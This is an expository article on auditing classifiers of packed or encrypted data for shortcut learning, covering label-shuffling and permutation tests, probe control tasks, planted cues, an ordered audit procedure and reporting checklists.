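When a packed program starts, a short routine from the packing tool (the packer) restores the original code in memory and runs it. Many malware detectors use static analysis, meaning they examine the file without running it. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) explains that static analysis of a packed file reveals only the unpacking routine and the compressed or encrypted data.

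Malware authors pack their programs to avoid detection, while makers of ordinary software do it to save space or protect their code from copying. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), which uses the surrogate-tree tool Trustee to look for shortcuts in malware classifiers, notes that packing is much more common among the malicious programs in typical training data. A classifier can therefore learn to detect packing instead of malware.

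Suppose 90% of the malicious programs in a dataset are packed, but only 10% of the harmless ones are. If the dataset has equal numbers of both, the rule "packed means malicious" is 90% accurate. On a company's computers, perhaps 1% of new programs are malicious. For every 10,000 new programs, the rule would flag 90 malicious ones and 990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

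In *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues ran the main experiments on this problem. They collected 50,724 real programs and determined which were malicious and which were packed. They then packed these programs with commercial and free packers and one of their own, producing another 341,444 files. Because they used the same packers on harmless and malicious programs, whether a file was packed no longer had to predict its label.

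When harmless and malicious programs in the training data used different packers, the classifiers associated particular packers with malware. When both classes used the same packers, the classifiers could still separate packed malware from packed harmless programs. Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that packers preserve some information useful for classification, contrary to what many researchers had assumed, but that this information does not necessarily reflect what the program does.

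Information about a program can survive packing in several ways. A packer may leave the program's icon and parts of its header readable, and larger programs usually produce larger packed files. Compression uses no secret key, so programs that begin with the same code can produce similar compressed data. Shared code may identify a family of malware, which most people would accept as genuine structure, but a missing icon may only reflect how the samples were collected.

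The classifiers did poorly on packers absent from the training data, and the researchers could craft malicious files that evaded them. As expected in theory, the classifiers also had trouble with the researchers' own packer, which encrypts the whole program with AES.

They also tested six products on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs, and found that products based on static machine learning often flagged harmless packed programs. This shortcut could enter the labels used in later research if researchers label a program as malicious when enough antivirus products flag it. A new classifier could then score well by detecting packing, even on a perfectly grouped test set.

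Some classifiers are meant to detect packing itself, because analysts want to know which files need closer examination. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) turns the bytes of a program into a greyscale image and trains networks to recognise packed files, with harmless and malicious programs in both classes. The uniform noise of compressed data is a valid cue for this task, but relying on signs of malware would be a shortcut.

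Even a cue that fits the claim may stop working. The entropy of packed data is usually close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, compared with around 6 for ordinary machine code. But a malware author can write each encrypted byte as two hexadecimal digits. This doubles the file's size and lowers its entropy to 4 bits per byte, but the content stays just as well hidden. Partly because packers use such disguises, recent work, including the 2025 paper on assembly language models, also examines the program's instructions.

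### Comparing the kinds of obscuring

The strongest available control depends on how the data was obscured.

| Method | What is known to be hidden | Strongest available control | Typical shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | All content except its length, if the keys and nonces are sound | Replace the ciphertext with random bytes of the same length | Addresses, sequence numbers |
| Masking | The covered pixels, but not the mask's outline | Train on silhouettes alone, then use one large mask for all pictures | Text markers, the size of the mask |
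| Filtering | The removed detail, unless the remaining detail carries the same information | Change the machine settings for the same subject | Exposure, position of the patient |
| Scrambling | Only what depends on the order of pixels or blocks, and not even that if the order is fixed | Draw a new order for every picture and train again | Background colour or texture |
| Packing | Most of the code, as long as nobody runs the program | Pack both classes with the same tools and test on new packers | The unpacking routine, high entropy |

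An evaluator can run the controls for encryption, masking and scrambling on the obscured data alone. Packing both classes with the same tools requires the original programs or a way to unpack the packed ones. Changing the machine settings requires several scans of the same patients, which most public collections were not designed to provide.

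## Running the tests as an audit

Each test gives only part of the evidence about a classifier, so an audit has to combine the results. The auditor should first check the tests themselves, because a bug in the evaluation code can produce a high score on data with no signal, and a weak test can miss a shortcut.

### Shuffled labels, null data and planted cues

The easiest check is to shuffle the labels, train again and score the new model. Shuffling removes any link between the labels and the inputs, so the average score should be at chance. *Decoding the future from past experience*, a study that tried to read people's predictions from scans of their visual cortex, repeated this 10,000 times and got averages of 50% and 49.8%. Single shuffles varied by about 5 percentage points, so one shuffled run at 55% would not have indicated a bug.

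Shuffling labels packet by packet would miss a leaky split, because it also breaks the link between flows and labels. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) describes a better method for medical data with many records per patient. Diagnoses are shuffled among patients, so that all of a patient's records get the same new label. A classifier that recognises patients can still score well above chance on the shuffled labels if the records are split at random, but the score falls to chance if each patient's records stay on one side of the split.

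Shuffling labels among whole patients reveals identity leakage without changing the split. It therefore answers some researchers' objection that scores fall under a grouped split because varied data makes the model underfit, not because the model had been recognising patients. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* used the method on movement data. With records split at random, classifiers could identify every child perfectly, and the shuffled diagnoses confirmed that this had inflated the scores.

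*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* points out that the method needs sources that each have a single label. It therefore works when the sources are flows, which usually belong to one website, but not when a source is a laptop that produced both chat and video traffic.

Null data is made to contain no signal, such as random bytes of one fixed length. The auditor runs it through the whole pipeline, including the scripts that prepare each class. This can catch faults that shuffling the labels after the data is prepared would hide, such as the script error that left the protocol number at 0 in Sharma and colleagues' early data.

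A planted cue tests for the opposite failure, in which the classifier misses a signal that is present. Suppose an auditor sets one bit of a 1,500-byte random payload to match the label in 60% of samples. A classifier that finds this bit can reach 60% accuracy. But with only 400 training samples, the best-matching of the other 12,000 or so bits will also match the label about 60% of the time by chance, so the classifier may well miss the planted one. If it does, a score of 50% on real ciphertext is little evidence against a signal of that size.

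The auditor also needs a control dataset that differs only in the link between cue and label. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) blends a small handwritten digit into the corner of every picture. The digit is random in the clean version, while in the other version it matches the class in at least 15 of 16 pictures, or 127 of 128, and appears either faintly or strongly. Because both versions contain digits, a model can't do better on one just because digits look unfamiliar.

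### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal representations to find out what information they contain. A high score can be misleading, because the probe may have memorised the answers itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a probe's score at predicting parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with its score on a control task. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random, so the probe could only succeed by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as the part-of-speech score minus the control score.

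| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large network does nearly as well on the nonsense task. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison. A linear probe scored higher on the first layer of the language model ELMo than on the second (97.2 versus 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 versus 26.0).

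For a traffic model, the auditor could assign each flow a random website label, split the packets randomly into training and test sets, and train a probe on the model's embeddings. If the probe predicts the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its score on the real labels is weak evidence that the embeddings describe websites.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises the method. One of its probes scored 74.5% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. A high control score may not be due to the probe, because the representation may already make words easy to identify. This is a problem for comparing probes, but less so for a shortcut audit. If the control score is high, the real score is poor evidence of genuine structure, whether the encoder or the probe makes flows easy to recognise.

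*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which of a language model's internal states will help it solve a task when copied into another run. Earlier states in a chain of reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's position. The paper therefore uses two controls. One gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In the main experiments, all 50 probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had learned more than position.

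### Shuffling labels within groups

Restricted permutation shuffles labels only among samples that share a suspected cue. In *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, Rao and colleagues (2017) shuffled labels within gender in one set of brain scans and within scanning site in another. Shuffling within each site preserves the link between site and label but breaks the link between scans and labels within that site. A model that does clearly better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must therefore have learned something besides the site.

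*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) applies this to classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from how people walk while carrying a phone. The patients were mostly older than the healthy participants, and a larger share were women. The AUC was above 0.81 on the real diagnoses and about 0.7 on diagnoses shuffled within groups of similar age and the same sex. From the difference, the paper estimates an AUC of around 0.66 without the influence of age and sex.

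A year later, members of the same team showed that this kind of estimate is usually biased. Suppose 90% of laptop 1's flows are chat and 90% of laptop 2's are video. A classifier recognises chat and video perfectly but cannot tell the laptops apart. Shuffling the labels within each laptop still leaves 90% of laptop 1's flows labelled "chat", so the classifier will agree with the shuffled label in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. It would be wrong to attribute this 82% to the laptops, because the classifier used only the content of the flows.

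Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, derive the bias for linear models. Let a be the effect of the confounder on a feature, b the effect of the label on that feature, and c the association between confounder and label, all on a standardised scale. The confounder contributes a × c to the association between feature and label, but after restricted permutation the expected association is

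a × c + b × c².

The extra term disappears only if the label has no effect of its own or is unrelated to the confounder. In the laptop example, a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.8, which gives an advantage of 0.64, or 82% accuracy. The Parkinson's estimate of 0.66 is therefore probably too low. Restricted permutation is still useful for testing whether a model has learned anything beyond a confounder, but not for measuring how much the confounder contributed.

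The groups also have to be narrow enough. When the 2018 study divided participants into only two age bands, much of the influence of age went undetected, while four bands captured about as much as five. If every group has a single label, as when each group is a flow, shuffling labels within groups changes nothing, so the auditor has to shuffle them between whole groups.

### Grading shortcut detectors

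Planted cues can also show how well a tool finds shortcuts, provided the model has learned the cues. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained sound classifiers on clips in which a target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. They checked that the classifiers had learned these cues before testing their tool, which finds the moments that matter most to the classifier, has six audio models describe them, and looks for recurring descriptions.

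Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse on clips without the accompanying sound, and the tool clearly named the cue for three of them. For the fourth, birds recorded in wind, it reported only a "continuous sound". It did not raise a false alarm for the fifth classifier, which had not learned its cue. It also named the right target for all five classifiers trained on clean data.

The test of what the classifiers had learned used different recordings for the clips with and without the cue, which weakens it. A classifier trained without wind had a recall of 0.845 on birds in wind and 0.762 on birds without it, so the windy clips were easier. That could explain almost half of the drop from 0.889 to 0.713 in the classifier trained with wind. The result for running water and women's speech is more convincing, because the classifier trained without the cue scored 0.829 on both sets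 of clips, while the one trained with it fell from 0.847 to 0.579.

Reported error rates need careful reading too. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports finding 79% of planted shortcuts, with no false positives on datasets without any shortcut. But in datasets where one class had a shortcut, the method wrongly flagged about 17% of the other classes.

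Hasić, Wang and colleagues had more success with rare cues in *Which Modality Decides?* (2026). Their method examines classifiers that read an image and a text together, and flags inputs for which the balance between the two is unusual. They planted markers in 2% of the inputs in one dataset and 6% in another, and the method separated marked from unmarked inputs with AUCs of 0.987 and 1.000, respectively. They warn that a common shortcut may look typical and escape notice. TCP sequence numbers, which occur in every packet, would be such a shortcut.

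A detector can find a cue without measuring how much the model depends on it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) planted a watermark in a growing share of zebra pictures. Once more than a quarter of them had it, the watermark's average importance rank among 12 image segments improved only slightly, from about 2.3 to 1.5, while its effect on accuracy grew from 3.6% to 50%. *Hide and Seek* (2026) therefore plants its coloured blocks at eleven rates, from none of the training images to all, and compares the attributions with the change in accuracy.

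Other tools are tested on shortcuts that people already know about. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to propose suspicious patterns in text and write each one as a short program. They keep the patterns that predict the label in two separate parts of the data, then edit them out of sentences to see whether the classifier's answer changes. On natural language inference, the edits confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for one classifier and 6 for another. On film reviews and similar texts, they confirmed none. This is good evidence that the method can distinguish the cues a classifier uses from those that are only present in the data. Its rediscovery of well-known word cues is less impressive, because the language model's training data may have included descriptions of them.

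Most of these tests use cues that a person can see, hear or read. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) that explanations do worse on hidden cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can work, based on comparisons between models trained with and without a planted cue, but an auditor rarely has a second model known to be clean. Before relying on any of these tools for encrypted traffic, it would be sensible to plant a cue in a packet header and see whether the tool finds it.

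### An order of work

Some tests make others unnecessary, and a mistake in an early step can invalidate everything after it. For a classifier of encrypted data, this order avoids most wasted work:

1. State the claim, because it decides which cues count as shortcuts.
2. List the visible metadata, including file names and the order of collection, and count how often each value occurs in only one class. Do this per class and in the unit the classifier reads. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* found that 88% of Netflix's combinations of ports and protocol occurred in no other application, but these carried only 23% of its packets.
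3. Confirm that the input is really obscured. If part of it is plain text, the theoretical limit on what a classifier can learn does not apply.
4. Choose the grouping, and take the grouping keys from the original records before masking anything. *Shortcut in Generalization* does this so that every masked version of the data has the same split. Then run the checks with shuffled labels, null data and a planted cue.
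5. Run the metadata-only baseline. It is cheap, and a high score tells the auditor which cues to test in the larger model.
6. Replace the hidden content with noise. For ciphertext this needs no key, and it tests a claim about hidden patterns more directly than anything else.
7. Equalise the metadata and retrain. This takes more work, but it shows whether anything else predicts the label.
8. Test elsewhere. New data is expensive and the result is hard to interpret without the earlier steps.
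9. Use explanations to find what the list missed, then test each suspect by changing it. Starting with explanations would tempt the auditor to stop at the first plausible story.

The auditor may have to repeat the steps. If an explanation in step 9 reveals an unlisted cue, the auditor should add that cue to the baseline and equalise it as well.

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a paper on detecting fake news and sarcasm, recommends a shorter protocol of three tests: one on held-out data, one on a second dataset without retraining, and one that controls for text length. These would catch many shortcuts, but only because the researchers already knew that length was the most likely one.

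### A constructed case

This example and its numbers are invented. A company says that its classifier can tell encrypted medical documents from encrypted legal ones by patterns in the ciphertext. On 2,000 independent test documents, half on each topic, it is 94% accurate. Random guessing would average 50%, with a standard error of 1.1 points, so luck can't explain the result.

The claim is about ciphertext, so headers and lengths count as shortcuts. The auditor gets these results:

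| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94% |
| Random forest trained on headers and lengths alone | 93% |
| Original classifier, with random bytes in place of the test documents' ciphertext | 94% |
| Same network retrained with equal headers and lengths | 50.3% |

The random forest result shows that headers and lengths could explain nearly all of the classifier's score. The one-point gap between the two models is too small to mean much. Replacing the ciphertext with random bytes leaves the score unchanged, so the classifier gets no measurable benefit from the ciphertext. After retraining on equalised data, the score is within one standard error of chance, so the network learned no other cues to replace the lost ones.

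The company's claim is therefore wrong. The classifier might still be useful for sorting documents by header and length, but the company would have to test that separate claim on another archive.

The last result does not rule out a weak signal, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48.1% to 52.5%. A test would need about 22,500 documents for a score of 51% to be three standard errors above chance. Planting a cue that raises accuracy by a few percentage points would show whether the network can learn such weak signals.

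Now suppose the retrained network scores 58% instead of 50.3%. That is about seven standard errors above chance, so some premise has failed. The auditor can find out which one by running further tests on the equalised documents, in this order:

| Next test | Result | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle labels among whole sources, keep the same split and retrain | Stays above 50% | Whether documents from one source, or copies of one document, are on both sides of the split |
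| Replace all ciphertext with random bytes and retrain | Stays near 58% | Metadata that the auditor missed, such as the number of encrypted blocks, padding or file order |
| The same | Falls to 50% | The supposed ciphertext itself, with the next test |
| Encrypt the test documents again with the same software under fresh keys and nonces | Falls to 50% | Reused keys or nonces, or memorised ciphertext |
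| The same | Stays near 58% | Plain text left in the file, or repeated blocks from ECB mode |

If the classifier still scores 58% when random bytes replace the ciphertext, there is no reason to examine the encryption, because the classifier reached that score without any ciphertext. If the score falls, the auditor should quickly check for readable file headers before trying any cryptanalysis.

### What each pattern of results means

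Many combinations of results do not settle the question.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among whole groups still give a score above chance | The split leaks or the code has a bug. Fix this before interpreting anything else. |
| The score is high under a random split and low under a grouped one | Inconclusive. The model recognised sources, or new sources are harder. Shuffling labels among whole groups under the random split can show whether there is a leak. |
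| Metadata alone matches the full model, and noise in place of the content changes nothing | Metadata explains the score. There is no evidence that the model uses the content. |
| Metadata alone matches the full model, but noise lowers the score | A shortcut is available, but this model also uses the content or unencrypted bytes mixed in with it. |
| Metadata alone scores at chance, and the full model scores high | Inconclusive. The baseline may be too weak or the list of metadata incomplete. |
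| Changing a field in the test data lowers the score, and retraining restores it | The field is not needed. Whether the original model used it is inconclusive. |
| Removing fields one at a time does nothing, but removing them together lowers the score | The fields are redundant, and the model can use any of them. |
| The score falls to chance after equalising, but the model also misses a planted cue | Inconclusive. The test is not sensitive enough. |
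| The score falls in a new environment | Inconclusive until the auditor has varied the cue and the environment separately. |
| The score holds in a new environment | The model works there. A shortcut that both environments share remains possible. |
| Explanations highlight nothing suspicious | No conclusion. |

A drop in performance after changing only the test data is probably the pattern people misread most often. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which covers detectors of synthetic speech, says that earlier work had no formal criterion for telling reliance on a shortcut from a mismatch between training and test data. It tries to supply one by altering pauses, frequencies and loudness while leaving the traces of speech synthesis intact. With ciphertext, it is easier to guarantee that such changes leave the relevant signal intact.

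### Auditors with limited access

An auditor without the key or the plaintext cannot encrypt documents again, but can still replace ciphertext with random bytes. The auditor can also equalise lengths by appending random bytes, which look like more ciphertext, as long as any length fields in the headers are updated too. The auditor still cannot distinguish memorised ciphertext from structure that survives encryption.

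Losing the right to retrain is a bigger handicap, because the auditor can no longer find out whether the model could perform well without a cue. The auditor can still train a metadata-only baseline, which is a separate model, if labelled data is available. The auditor also cannot change how the developer split the data, but can record new flows, which cannot have been in the training set. The auditor can still alter the test data too, preferably with realistic replacement values.

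An auditor without access to the model's internals can use Hasić and colleagues' method, which needs only the model's score for each class, or Bolaños and colleagues' method. If the auditor has the weights but no labels for a suspected cue, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes searching a frozen image model's internal representations for directions that correspond to spurious attributes. A person still has to work out what each direction represents.

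An auditor who has only the predictions, true labels and recording details can still check whether predictions depend on a suspected cue among samples with the same true label. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of the chat flows from laptop 1 but only 60% of those from laptop 2. Something about the laptop affects the predictions, although chat on laptop 2 may be harder to recognise.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommended tests of this kind in 2019 as an alternative to restricted permutation. In *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (2022), Spisak developed a version that does not assume normal distributions or linear relationships. Applied to models trained on brain scans from 1,865 people, it revealed previously unreported confounders and showed that standard corrections sometimes fail to remove them.

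### What authors should disclose

Outside auditors depend on what authors report. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues describe ten common pitfalls, including spurious correlations, biased samples and tests run only in a laboratory. They checked 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the pitfalls in every paper. They recommend explanation methods for finding spurious correlations. These methods are a reasonable first step, but they are not enough on their own for encrypted inputs.

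The REFORMS checklist, which Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024, covers all sciences that use machine learning. It has 32 questions in eight sections, agreed on by 19 researchers from several fields. In the section on leakage, the most relevant here, authors explain how they separated training from test data, how they dealt with duplicates and related samples, and why each input is legitimate for the task. An author who has to justify every input is less likely to leave a sequence number in by accident.

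General checklists leave out details that matter for traffic. *Shortcut in Generalization* asks authors to report whether a sample is a packet or a flow, which object they grouped by, and whether they applied each change to the test data alone or also to the training data. It also asks how many hosts, address pairs and flows the training and test data share, because the name of a split does not reveal this. In its own experiments on the 120 websites, grouping by source address lowered a simple classifier's macro-F1 to 37.6%, and masking further identifiers then changed little. The same masking could have had a much larger effect with another grouping.

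Authors who report a score at chance should also report the size of the smallest planted cue their pipeline could detect. If they can't release the addresses for privacy reasons, they should publish random codes for each sample's flow, device and recording. Other researchers could then group the data differently without learning who produced it.
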